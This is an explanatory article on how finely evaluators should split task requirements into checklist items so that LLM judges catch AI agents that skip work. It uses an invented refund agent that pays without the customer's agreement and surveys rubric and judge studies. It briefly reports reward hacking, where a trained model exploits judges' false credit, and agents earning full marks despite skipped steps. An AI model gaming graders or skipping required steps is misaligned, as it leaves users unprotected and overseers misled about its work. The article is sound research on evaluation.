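# How finely to split task requirements when checking AI agents for skipped work

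## Requirement checklists and skipped requirements

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It searches files, queries databases, sends messages, and uses the results to choose its next step. Much of this work has no single correct output for a program to check against, so evaluators often split the task into a checklist and have a second language model, the judge, decide whether the agent completed each item. The grade depends on how the evaluator splits the task, as well as on the agent and the judge. A checklist of two broad items and one of twenty-four narrow items can cover the same task but produce very different grades for an agent that left out only one thing.

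How much of the task a single item covers is called granularity. A coarse item covers a lot, a fine item very little.

### How a checklist grades an agent

Take an invented case. A shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and its instructions contain six requirements, a requirement being anything the task asks the agent to do, produce or avoid. The agent must:

- (a) verify the customer's identity;
- (b) check that the purchase falls within the 30-day return window;
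- (c) get the customer's explicit agreement to the amount before paying;
- (d) refund the original payment method;
- (e) log the reason for the refund;
- (f) email the customer a confirmation.

On the run in question the agent does all of this except (c). It works out the amount and pays without asking.

The run leaves two kinds of evidence. The trajectory records the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The finished output may be a document, a changed database or a payment. The two can conflict. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a booking, though the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

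Evaluators differ in whether they show the judge the trajectory or the finished state. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop software, gives its judge the task, one checklist item, the whole trajectory and the screenshots. Under its published prompt, the judge must ignore every other requirement. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, the judge is an agent that opens the finished file or application and grades one item per turn. This choice matters a great deal for requirement (c), because the customer's agreement would be in the conversation, while the finished state, with its paid refund, log entry and email, would look the same whether or not the customer agreed.

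A verdict is usually either met or unmet, sometimes with a third value for cases the judge cannot decide. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source grading framework of the same name that calls the judge separately for each item and requires a written reason with each verdict. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) let the judge answer yes, no or abstain, and accept only tool outputs and file contents as evidence, not the agent's own statement that it did something.

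They had a model write checklists for 87 tool-using tasks. The checklists have 4 to 15 items, with a median of eight. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a personal computer, has 3 to 13 items per task, and *iOSWorld* (2026), a similar one for phones, has 4 to 13. These counts don't show how finely the checklists split the requirements, because eight items are coarse for a task with thirty requirements but fine-grained for a task with four.

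### From verdicts to a score

The simplest score is the pass ratio, the share of items that the judge marks as met. An influential early version comes from *INFOBENCH* (2024), by Qin, Song and colleagues, a benchmark of 500 written instructions with 2,250 yes/no questions attached. It tested single text answers, before agents were the main concern. Its score, the decomposed requirements following ratio, is

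$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of requirements in instruction $i$, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the answer meets the $j$-th of them and 0 if it does not. One instruction calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each opening with the word "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. The benchmark turns this into eight questions. The rule for answering them is strict: one review that runs to a second sentence makes the answer to "is each review one sentence long?" a no, and so does an answer that lacks the relevant part altogether.

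The argument for splitting requirements was that people agree more about small questions than about large ones. Three experts graded answers to 50 of the instructions, first with an overall mark from 1 to 5 and then with the yes/no questions. Their agreement on how pairs of models ranked, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.284 with the overall mark and 0.532 with the questions. The questions made the graders more consistent, though they still disagreed a good deal. The comparison did not test whether the questions catch a requirement that the writer of the answer ignored.

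The formula pools the items from all instructions, so an instruction with eight items counts for more than one with three. Agent benchmarks tend to compute a ratio for each task and then average the ratios. Many also give items unequal weights, and the checklist is then usually called a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the general form as the sum of each item's weight times its score. If the weights add up to one, this sum is also a pass ratio.

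The main alternative is all-must-pass grading, where a run passes only if the judge marks every item as met. *ShellBench* calls this all-or-nothing grading, and does not pass a run if the judge finds even one item ambiguous. *MyPCBench* reports both kinds of score, as "rubric score" and "perfect rate".

In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) give the best argument for strict grading. They test agents on office work under company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, and they hold that a workflow fails if it violates even one control. Code grades the runs, so judge error doesn't affect the scores. The best of thirty model configurations passed 36.2% of its runs. When the researchers forgave one failed item per run, the top configurations' scores roughly doubled, so runs with exactly one failure were about as common as clean ones. Scoring by the share of items passed would have put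 most of those one-failure runs above 90%, since the average checklist had almost 13 items.

All-must-pass scoring discards information about how many requirements a run met. Qin, Yin and Wang show three runs of the same sales-analysis task that all failed the official test, though by their checklist the runs had met three, five and nine of nine requirements. They report the ratio of requirements met because this difference is useful to anyone trying to improve the agent. They also report a second score that drops to zero on any violation, because a high ratio can hide a fatal violation.

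### Why a skipped requirement is hard to notice

A skipped requirement, or omission, is one that the agent did not carry out, as opposed to one it carried out badly. In the judge prompt of *SkillCoach* (2026), a system for grading how agents follow written procedures, a step is "missing" if there is no evidence that the agent did it, "wrong" if the agent tried and got it wrong, and "partial" if the agent did some of it. Requirement (c) is missing in the refund example because the agent never asked the customer to agree, but it would be wrong if the agent had asked the customer to agree to the wrong sum.

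A judge can check a wrong sum against the order record, but a question that the agent never asked leaves no such trace. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests nearly this situation in a simulated support desk with a fixed refund procedure. Mohammadi generated correct runs and then changed one step at a time. In one type of fault, the agent pays the refund without the required eligibility check. The payment tool allows this, as a real one would, and the customer receives the same reply as in the correct run.

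Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often. It had therefore detected nothing, and a stronger model would do no better, because the faulty and correct runs gave the judge identical input. When the same model saw the full trajectory and was told to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its results fell in between. So the judge needed the trajectory, and telling it what to look for helped considerably. The perfect result is a best case, because the procedure was short and the faults were artificial, with one per run.

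Real benchmarks have the same blind spot. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe a run in which an airline agent cancelled two duplicate bookings and earned full marks, because the database ended in the right state. The agent had skipped the step of looking the bookings up again to confirm the cancellations. (Whether that step was a requirement is open to argument: the authors' tool had predicted it as part of a sensible plan.)

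Language models are worse at noticing what is absent than what is present, even with all the evidence in view. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a poem and a copy with lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Three models that scored about 99.5% at finding inserted lines scored between 30% and 74% at finding removed ones. Putting a marker where each gap was raised scores by 35.7% on average across the tests. Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is the attention mechanism, which relates pieces of the input to one another, because a gap is not a piece of the input and so can't be attended to. Those models are now old, but a newer one shows the same pattern. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had GPT-5.1 review lists of acceptable answers. It caught wrong entries more often than it raised false alarms about them, but it caught missing entries no more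 often than it raised false alarms about those.

The closest evidence on judges comes from medicine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single planted error, and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.50 is chance. The judges answered without reasoning first, which probably made them less accurate. The weakness on omissions may also be specific to models, because in a study the paper cites, physicians reviewing drafted messages missed omissions and errors at about the same rate.

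The judge caught more omissions when it first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. It flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. The best of the eight designs that scored the note as a whole flagged 8.3% at a similar false-alarm rate. The new procedure also gave the judge room to reason, so the list may not account for all of the improvement, and the judge still missed most of the omissions. The paper's explanation is still convincing. A judge asked "does the note record the penicillin allergy?" has a specific fact to look up, which it lacks when asked "is anything missing?"

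A checklist can catch an omission only if some item depends on what the agent skipped. Anthropic's guide also sketches a refund task, with three required tool calls: verify identity, process the refund, and send a confirmation. The refund run above contains all three, and it would pass those checks because no item in the sketch concerns the customer's agreement.

### One refund, three checklists

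Suppose, then, that the evaluator does cover all six requirements, and has only to decide how finely to divide them.

The coarse checklist has two items. "The agent established that the customer was entitled to a refund" covers (a) and (b), and "the agent carried out the refund as the instructions prescribe" covers (c) to (f). Both are compound items, meaning that each contains requirements an agent can meet separately. The middle checklist has one item for each letter. These are atomic items, meaning that none has an important part the agent could skip while doing the rest. The fine checklist keeps those six and adds 18 trivial items, which almost any run would meet, such as that the refund is greater than zero, the log entry contains text, the email has a subject line, and the agent wrote in the customer's language.

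| Checklist | Items | Met, if every verdict is correct | Pass ratio | All-must-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2 | 1/2 | 50% | fail |
| One item per requirement | 6 | 5/6 | 83% | fail |
| Fine | 24 | 23/24 | 96% | fail |

The agent did the same thing in every row, and the judge made no mistakes. A team that required a pass ratio of 90% would reject the run under the first two checklists and accept it under the third.

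The agent did three of the four things the second coarse item requires: it sent the money to the right card, logged the reason, and emailed the customer. The customer never agreed, so the correct verdict is still "unmet". If the judge gives false credit, marking the item as met because most of it is done, the coarse score becomes 2/2. The run then passes under both scoring rules, and no verdict records the missing agreement.

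If checklist items are too coarse, the verdicts may therefore not show that the agent skipped a requirement. If the items are too fine, the verdicts do show the omission, but it barely lowers the score.

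## What makes a requirement atomic

The six-item refund checklist gives each requirement its own item. To write a similar checklist, an evaluator needs a way to tell where one requirement ends and the next begins, and the definitions in use differ on this.

Many rubric writers make each item check only one thing. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on training language models with rubrics, asks that each item "evaluate exactly one distinct aspect". *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes the same rule in the prompt for its rubric-writing model. Both give the example of an item that requires an answer to identify George Washington as the first US president and to mention that he served two terms. An answer can do either without the other, so the item is split in two.

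The example is easy because the two facts are clearly separate. Elsewhere the rule depends on what counts as an aspect. *PReMISE* (2026), which screens rubrics for faults, rejects "clear AND concise" as two qualities in one item. *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models follow instructions in six languages, goes further. Its guide for annotators splits a request for a "short, concise summary" into one item for short and another for concise. These are arguably two aspects, since a long report can be concise and a short note can be wordy. Still, most summaries would get the same verdict on both, and the person asking probably had a single thing in mind.

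*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, gives a more practical test, which is that no answer should be both right and wrong under a single item. An evaluator can apply this by trying to imagine a half-right output. That is easy for the Washington item, but it is also easy for almost any other. For example, an agent could email the refund customer a confirmation but leave the subject line blank.

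### Why "and" is a poor guide

Both *Chasing the Tail* and Shen and colleagues advise that most items containing the word "and" can be split. Looking for "and" is a reasonable way to find compound items, but a bad way to decide which of them to split.

Some sentences contain two requirements without using the word "and". Li and colleagues give the example of a "neutral but informative tone", since a text can be neutral without being informative. Prohibitions can join two requirements with "or". An agent told not to reveal a customer's address or phone number can keep one private and reveal the other. The word "each" can create many more requirements. INFOBENCH has an item on the length of each hotel review, and an answer can get the length wrong in any of the ten reviews.

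Other pairs belong together in spite of the "and". In *Rubricon*, a system in which a language model writes and refines rubrics, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) tell the model to split "include the tradeoffs and a recommendation" into two requirements, but to treat a request to show all your thinking and intermediate steps as one requirement about showing the work. They also let an item combine elements that only make sense together. Suppose an agent must send a customer the number of a parcel locker and the code that opens it. If the agent sends only one of these, the customer can't open the locker, but two separate items would still award half marks.

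Whether an agent can do one act without the other may depend on its tools. "Debit the shop's account and credit the customer's" is one requirement if a single payment call does both, and two if the agent has to make each entry itself. The wording is the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to know what the agent's tools allowed it to do.

### When one item implies another

*DIALEVAL* (Basta and Kaafar, 2026) uses one language model to split an instruction into items and another to judge them. Each item must be indivisible, and meeting one item must never automatically mean meeting another.

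Their own worked example shows how hard this is to do. The instruction is to change a sentence from the first person to the third while keeping its meaning, and the model can paraphrase or expand the sentence to make it read better. The system extracts four items: the pronouns change, the meaning stays, the answer includes "acceptable paraphrasing or expansion", and the prose improves. It marks the third item as depending on the second, and the fourth as depending on both, so the items don't seem independent. The larger mistake is treating "you can paraphrase" as a requirement when it only gives permission. GPT-4 changed the pronouns correctly, kept the meaning and left the rest of the sentence alone. It scored 0.50, but would have received full marks without the two items that came from the permission.

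The system does match human graders fairly well overall. On 200 answers to INFOBENCH instructions, its scores were 90.38% accurate, compared with 86.92% for INFOBENCH's own automatic judge. It also used more items on the harder instructions, averaging 5.4 where the human-written checklists had 4.2. But this is weak evidence for finer items, because Basta and Kaafar also changed how the judge treats different kinds of requirement. Their accuracy figure also compares the share of items met, so the system and a human could both score an answer at 75% while disagreeing about which requirement it missed.

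Researchers disagree about the ban on implied items. Take two possible items for the refund: "the agent issued a refund" and "the refund went to the original payment method". The second implies the first, so Basta and Kaafar's condition rules out the pair. Shen and colleagues would also drop one, since their check for duplicates catches any item whose meaning falls wholly inside another's. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues nine ways rubrics fail, but it does not count a prerequisite as redundant if it measures something distinct, as with "code compiles" and "passes tests".

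Whether to keep an item that another item implies depends largely on the scoring rule. Suppose one item requires a program to compile and a second requires it to pass its tests. If the score is the share of items passed, a program that doesn't compile scores 0/2, and one that compiles but fails its tests scores 1/2. With only the second item, both programs score zero, so the implied item lets the score distinguish them. If every item must pass, the implied item can't change a correct result, and it gives the judge one more chance to make a mistake. Whether the items in a checklist should be independent therefore depends on how the evaluator combines the verdicts. Independence has no bearing on whether a single item is atomic.

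### Why there is no smallest unit

That leaves indivisibility, which sounds absolute. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, tried to define it for fact-checking, where a system splits an answer into claims and checks each one. They concede that the meaning of "atomic" has long been contentious. Drawing on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, they define an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact about a property of an individual or a relation between individuals, and they give it four properties:

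- **Indivisibility:** nobody can split the claim into simpler ones without losing meaning.
- **Semantic integrity:** the claim keeps enough information to stay consistent with the original and unambiguous.
- **Verifiability:** it states a fact worth checking, as opposed to common knowledge or an opinion.
- **Context independence:** a reader can judge it without the sentences around it.

The first property favours smaller pieces, and the other three limit how small they can get. "The agent refunded the original payment method" splits into three claims: there was an original payment method, the agent made a refund, and the refund went to that method. The first claim isn't worth checking, so the verifiability property excludes it. But whether a claim is worth checking depends on who is checking and why, so the definition relies on a judgement about purpose, though it was supposed to describe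 the facts themselves.

Zhang and colleagues had people split 500 Chinese answers into 4,956 claims by this definition, then asked language models to do the same. GPT-3.5, given only the definition, scored 28 out of 100 for overlap with the human claims, on a measure that tolerates rewording. A small model fine-tuned on 350 of the annotated answers scored 66. These models are old, and the fine-tuned one also learned the annotators' phrasing, but the wide gap suggests that the annotators shared habits for splitting claims that the definition doesn't state.

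One solution is to keep splitting claims until they can't be split further. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a system that checks generated text against its sources, uses a language model to rewrite each claim as a set of simpler ones, then puts the results back in the queue. When the model returns only one claim, the system treats that claim as final. It also skips claims it has already processed and, in the paper's experiments, stops after 20 attempts to prevent endless loops. In the paper's example, "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare" becomes one claim about the two acquisitions and another about their purpose.

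The claim about the acquisitions still contains a number and a date, and the evidence for it might be in two documents that mention one startup each. The splitting stops there because the model identifies no further parts, and a different model might identify more. The system tolerates this variation because it never scores the small pieces. It uses them to search for evidence and then gives one verdict on the original claim, which counts as fully supported only if every part is. The same method would suit a checklist in which a judge needs to look for several things but the evaluator wants a single verdict, though it wouldn't record which part failed.

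### The best size depends on the verifier

Splitting could instead stop at the size the checking model handles best. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, looked for that size by experiment. They measure how much a claim contains as

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of pieces of information})$$

where one piece is a single nontrivial fact. Despite the name, a higher value means a coarser claim: one fact scores 0, two facts score 1, four score 2 and sixteen score 4. Lu and colleagues started from single facts that human annotators had picked out of text by ChatGPT and Perplexity, such as "The String is a collection of poetry". They merged these in pairs, again and again, up to sixteen facts. They also had a model split the single facts further, to a level of −1, which produced near-empty claims such as "String exists".

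They then gave claims of every size to three small language models, each with three kinds of prompt: one with retrieved passages as evidence, one with worked examples and one with neither. They call a model together with its prompt a verifier. For each claim they recorded the verifier's confidence, the gap between the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false":

$$\text{confidence} = |P(\text{true}) - P(\text{false})|$$

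Confidence peaked at different claim sizes for different models. With retrieved passages, Llama3-8B was most confident about single facts, an older Llama-7B about pairs, and a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, fine-tuned for this kind of fact-checking, about groups of four. Changing the prompt for the same model also moved the peak.

The experiment does not isolate why the models did best with claims of different sizes. Weaker models needing smaller claims can't fully explain it, because the smallest of the three models did best with the largest claims. A plausible explanation is that a large claim gives the verifier more to check at once, a small one lacks details that help it find and interpret the evidence, and models differ in which problem they handle worse.

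The verifier's confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 across all conditions, so Lu and colleagues used confidence as a stand-in for accuracy, which can't be measured without correct labels. They used reinforcement learning to train a small policy to decide whether to split each claim in two, rewarding splits that made the verifier more confident. On claims of two and four facts, the policy led to confidence that was on average 0.07 higher than with four other splitting methods. On the Perplexity claims, it raised accuracy by 0.12. Both measures are on a scale from 0 to 1.

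On the ChatGPT claims, confidence rose but accuracy did not. For four-fact claims with retrieved passages, the trained policy had the highest confidence of the five methods and the lowest accuracy, 0.652 against 0.809 to 0.887. The higher figures may overstate how well the other methods work. With other prompts, several of them scored exactly 0.835, as a verifier would by rejecting every claim if 83.5% of them were false. Lu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to ChatGPT's claims being more complex and less well sourced than the verifier could handle. An evaluator who chooses an item size based on the judge's confidence could be misled in the same way.

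These verifiers are far weaker than current judges, so the particular sizes are of little use now. For checklists, the important finding is that the same split can suit one judge and not another, and you can't tell which judge it suits from a definition alone.

### From claims to requirements

Some of this applies directly to requirements. One undone part leaves a requirement unmet, just as one false part makes a claim false. Context independence matters at least as much for a checklist. The judge in *Rubricon* receives only the answer and one item, without the task, so given the item "the customer agreed", it would have to guess what the customer had agreed to.

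The main difference is that a fact-checker splits what a model wrote, whereas a checklist writer splits what the task asked for. Every sentence in the refund agent's confirmation email could be true, and a perfect fact-checker would pass them all without detecting that the agent never asked for agreement. Zhang and colleagues set instructions aside before splitting because a sentence such as "Don't blindly follow the trend anymore" is neither true nor false. A method built for plain statements of fact also offers little help with the steps, order, conditions and permissions that instructions contain, as in the paraphrasing example of a permission.

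Lu and colleagues' verifiers decided whether a stated fact was true. Looking for a step that an agent left out is a different task, so their result is only a hypothesis for skipped work.

### Stopping where a skip no longer matters

A checklist meant to catch skipped requirements can use that purpose to decide when to stop splitting them. Under the definition used for the refund checklists, an item is atomic if it has no part an agent could skip, in a way that matters, while doing the rest. A part therefore needs its own item if an agent could leave it out and still do the rest, someone would mind the omission, and the rest would still be worth something.

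The item "the agent carried out the refund as the instructions prescribe" is not atomic, because an agent could pay the customer but forget to log the reason, and the shop would mind the omission. The email's subject line doesn't get its own item, because nobody would mind if it were blank. Aich and colleagues' definition handles the subject line less well. They call an item non-atomic if it bundles requirements that a judge could score independently and has no rule for partial credit, and a judge could score the subject line independently.

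Requirement (c), the customer's explicit agreement to the amount before payment, stays whole, like the locker number and its code. An agent could pay first and ask afterwards, but agreement that comes too late protects nobody, so meeting only part of the requirement is worth nothing. The item has to keep the words "to the amount" and "before paying", or a judge would be right to pass an agent that asked too late. Requirement (b) also stays whole, because looking up the purchase date is useless unless the agent compares it with the 30-day limit.

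How many items a requirement needs can depend on the setting. If the law obliged the shop to state the refunded amount in its confirmation, an email without the amount would still tell the customer that money was coming, but the omission would now matter to the shop. Requirement (f) would then need two items, even though its wording had not changed. Requirement (a) would also need two if the shop's rules called for both an order number and a postcode to verify identity, since a match on one still gives some assurance.

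These questions call for judgement, and the available checks on that judgement are weak. Li and colleagues had two annotators review the items for a tenth of their instructions. The annotators rated 95.9% of the items atomic and agreed with each other 96.6% of the time. But two people who each approved 96% of items at random would agree about 92% of the time, and both annotators were using the guide that separates "short" from "concise". Automatic measures can improve when items become less atomic. When Aich and colleagues took 60 expert-written rubrics and merged half the items in pairs, the items' measured relevance to the task's objectives went up, because a merged item touches more of them. An evaluator who used that measure to choose between checklists would tend to pick the one with more compound items.

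## How a coarse item lets a partial omission pass

The coarse item "the agent carried out the refund as the instructions prescribe" covers four requirements, and the refund agent skipped one of them, getting the customer's agreement. The correct verdict is "unmet", but a judge can easily answer "met".

### How the judge arrives at "met"

The judge searches the trajectory for evidence that bears on the item and finds a payment to the right card, a log entry and an email. Each is good evidence that the agent followed the instructions, and the judge can cite all three in a convincing explanation for a verdict of "met". Nothing in the trajectory points to the question the agent didn't ask, and the item doesn't mention agreement. To notice the omission, the judge has to go back to the instructions, work out that the item covers four things, and look for all of them. If it stops after finding three,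 it wrongly gives the agent credit for the whole item.

If an item spelled out the four requirements, the judge would have less to work out. The judge would still have to decide whether each one was met and then give a single answer for all four, so three clear successes could outweigh one omission.

Suppose an agent does every part of a compound item except one. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge wrongly credits the compound item, and $f$ the probability that the same judge wrongly credits the missing part when it is a separate item. The omission goes undetected with probability $q$ under the coarse checklist and $f$ under the split one, so splitting helps only when $f < q$.

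The size of the gap depends on why the judge goes wrong. Suppose that a judge with the compound item checks the missing part with probability $a$, and answers "met" if it doesn't check. Suppose also that when it does check, it is exactly as reliable as it would be with the part alone. Then

$$q = (1-a) + af, \qquad q - f = (1-a)(1-f)$$

Splitting helps most when the judge often overlooks the part but judges it well when asked about it directly. A judge that overlooks the part 40% of the time and gets 10% of direct questions wrong has a $q$ of 0.46 and an $f$ of 0.10. If it got 80% of direct questions wrong, $q$ would be 0.88 and $f$ would be 0.80, so splitting would hardly help. Rewording the items also can't help a judge that sees only the finished state of the refund.

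In this simple model $f$ is never above $q$, but in practice it can be, because splitting may remove context. A judge given only "the customer agreed" could accept the customer's opening message, "yes, I'd like a refund". A judge reading the full procedure would be more likely to see that this message doesn't count.

### A correct "unmet" doesn't identify the gap

Even when the judge correctly marks the coarse item unmet, the verdict doesn't show which requirements the agent skipped. The agent may have skipped the agreement, the log entry, or both, and all fifteen possible combinations of skipped requirements produce the same verdict. The judge's written reason may name a missing part, but once the judge has found one, it has no need to look for others. A team therefore can't use this item to measure how often its agent pays without asking.

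Rubric writers often object instead that compound items are too harsh. In an example from Tkachenko and colleagues, an answer that includes the Greek alphabet but doesn't state that it has 24 letters earns nothing, even though it is half right. Giving points for each part, which Aich and colleagues accept, would solve that, but the judge would then have to assess each part, so the item would work much like separate items.

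*From Structure to Validity* (2026) uses a language model to generate and refine rubrics. It keeps the compound item as a heading, and the model splits it into parts that must all hold. Only atomic parts can serve as final items. For the refund, the heading would still be a properly conducted refund, and the verdicts beneath it would show that the agreement was missing.

Partial credit makes the effect of splitting easy to misread. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, describes a way to isolate that effect: replace one compound item worth $P$ points with $N$ items worth $P/N$ each, leave the other items alone, and have the same judge regrade the same answers. The study predicts that scores will rise when the parts were joined by "and", because an answer that meets only some of them can now earn some of the points. It predicts that scores will fall when the parts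 were joined by "or", because meeting one part used to earn all the points. For items that deduct points, both predictions reverse.

The first prediction is reasonable, but a higher score after splitting doesn't mean that the judge has become more lenient. Take an answer that meets all but one of the $N$ parts, and assume the judge gets the completed parts right. The compound item earns an average share $q$ of its points. After splitting, the average share is

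$$\frac{N-1+f}{N}$$

Suppose an item has four parts and the agent skips one. If the judge passes the whole item 40% of the time ($q = 0.4$) but passes the missing part only 10% of the time when it is judged separately ($f = 0.1$), splitting the item raises the chance of catching the omission from 60% to 90%. The average score also rises, from 40% to about 78% of the points, because the agent now gets credit for the three parts it completed. An evaluator who wants to know whether splitting catches more omissions therefore has to count the verdicts on the missing part, since the score can rise even when the judge catches more of them.

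### How much false credit comes from compound items

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, counted how often judges make this mistake compared with others. Reward hacking is when a model learns to raise its score without getting correspondingly better at the task. They trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions and rewarded it according to a judge's verdicts on a rubric. For each subject, they did one training run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

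A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same items. The panel had no influence on the training. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a false credit when the training judge credited an item that all three panel members rejected. They collected 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the item and the explanations from the training judge and the panel, then wrote one sentence on why the training judge had gone wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into six kinds of error.

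| What the training judge accepted | Share of false credits |
|---|---|
| One part of an item that required several | 32.9% |
| Fewer examples than the item asked for | 3.1% |
| A claim that the answer never stated but the judge inferred | 17.9% |
| The main claim without the required reason, contrast or qualifier | 16.6% |
| A related but different idea | 8.3% |
| The right topic without the specific claim | 21.1% |

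The first two rows cover compound items that the answer met only in part, and they account for 36.0% of the false credits. The fourth row arguably belongs with them, since an answer can recommend something without explaining why. Including it raises the share to just over half.

Splitting would probably not remove the remaining errors. Even when an item contains only one requirement, a judge can infer an unstated claim from context or accept the right topic in place of the specific claim, and these errors keep $f$ above zero. In the refund example, such a judge might decide that a customer who asked for a refund had implicitly agreed to the amount.

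The grading prompt told the judges to answer "true" only if the answer met every part of an item, but this was not enough for these judges, which graded all of an answer's items in one call. As an exception, an answer didn't need to contain everything in a list that followed words such as "including" or "for example". This makes sense for lists of examples, but it can also apply to lists of required steps. If the item is "the agent followed the refund procedure, including getting the customer's agreement, logging the reason and sending an email", a judge could pass a refund run that skipped one of those steps and still be following the prompt.

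Mahmoud and colleagues did not split the compound items and regrade the answers, so they did not test whether splitting removes any of these errors and have no measure of $f$. Their figures don't give $q$ either, because they are shares of all false credits. A 36% share would be unremarkable if most of the items were compound, but it would suggest that compound items are especially error-prone if few were. Some of the 53,447 verdicts were probably correct, because the panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers, its unanimous rejections matched the "fail" labels of human experts only moderately well, with a score of about 80 out of 100.

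GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, yet the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges. The mix also changed little across subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect limits of grading with rubrics rather than the weaknesses of a particular model. Two judges are a small sample for that conclusion, and the same model wrote the descriptions of both judges' errors. If the pattern holds, a better judge would miss fewer partial omissions, leaving less for splitting to fix, but compound items would still account for about a third of the remaining false credit.

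### One verdict for the whole task

The coarsest possible checklist has a single item, asking whether the output as a whole is good enough. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared this kind of overall verdict with three ways of breaking the judgement down. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and the answer it has to grade. It decides whether the reference supports the answer fully, partly or not at all, and an answer that is correct but leaves out some of the reference should count as partly supported. All four designs use a single call:

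- **Answer claims:** the judge lists the claims in the answer and checks each one against the reference.
- **Overall verdict:** the judge considers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without listing claims.
- **Reference claims:** the judge lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the answer covers each one.
- **Both:** the judge makes both lists.

The most demanding test of omissions used 200 questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers must cover several readings. Zhang gave the judge two answers to each question. One was an exact copy of the reference, and the other contained only half of the short answers a complete response needs. Every judge accepted at least 94% of the copies under every design, so the designs differ mainly in their results on the half-answers. The table shows the share of half-answers that each judge correctly marked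 as partly supported, with the average number of tokens per call on ASQA (input and output combined) in brackets.

| Judge | Answer claims | Overall verdict | Reference claims | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% (570) | 70.0% (493) | 95.0% (631) | 80.0% (852) |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% (475) | 46.5% (410) | 87.0% (526) | 61.0% (701) |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% (505) | 45.5% (424) | 74.5% (547) | 52.0% (738) |
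| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% (588) | 62.0% (507) | not run | not run |

Listing the reference's claims was the most accurate design for all three judges that used it, and it took 28% to 29% more tokens than the overall verdict. Listing the answer's claims also took more tokens than the overall verdict, but it was the least accurate design for every judge. Splitting a judgement can therefore make it worse at finding omissions if the pieces come from the answer instead of the reference.

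In one of Zhang's examples, the question is when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. According to the reference, construction began on 28 July 1923, but work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. A partial answer gives only the first date. A judge that lists the answer's claims finds its one claim in the reference and marks the answer as fully supported. A judge that lists the reference's claims has two to check, and finds that the answer omits the arch date.

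On a sample of 50 answers, Claude Opus 4.6 was 78% accurate with both the original answer-claims prompt and a version that explicitly asked about completeness. Three versions of the overall-verdict prompt scored between 88% and 94% on the same sample. Raising the judge's output limit did not close the gap either. The judge needed a list of what the answer should have contained, which it could not get from the answer itself.

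Making both lists gave results between those of either list alone and used about a third more tokens than listing only the reference's claims. Zhang doesn't establish why. Perhaps a long list of confirmed claims makes the judge more likely to give a favourable verdict, even when the other list shows gaps.

An agent evaluator who checks each action in the trajectory, instead of starting from the shop's instructions, makes the same kind of mistake as a grader who checks only the claims in an answer.

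Gaps were easier to see on QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, and there the overall verdict recognised between 98.5% and 99.5% of the half-answers, depending on the judge. Listing the reference's claims used 63% to 69% more tokens, with almost no room to improve on that rate. So a coarse item isn't always lenient, and $q$ can be close to zero when the omission is obvious.

Listing the answer's claims is not always a mistake. Zhang also tested this design on TruthfulQA, where the bad answers are common misconceptions, and it was at least as accurate as the overall verdict for all four judges. A misconception is a claim in the answer, so the list will contain it.

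### Whether the missing content mattered

Zhang built the half-answers by a fixed rule, and the reference-claims judge checks almost exactly what that rule defines. Its high accuracy shows that it enforces complete coverage of the reference, which may be more than the question required. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand, including 20 from ASQA, and judged nine of the ASQA half-answers to be fully supported. One question was when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US constitution. The half-answer gave the ratification date but left out the date Congress passed the amendment, which was not part of the question.

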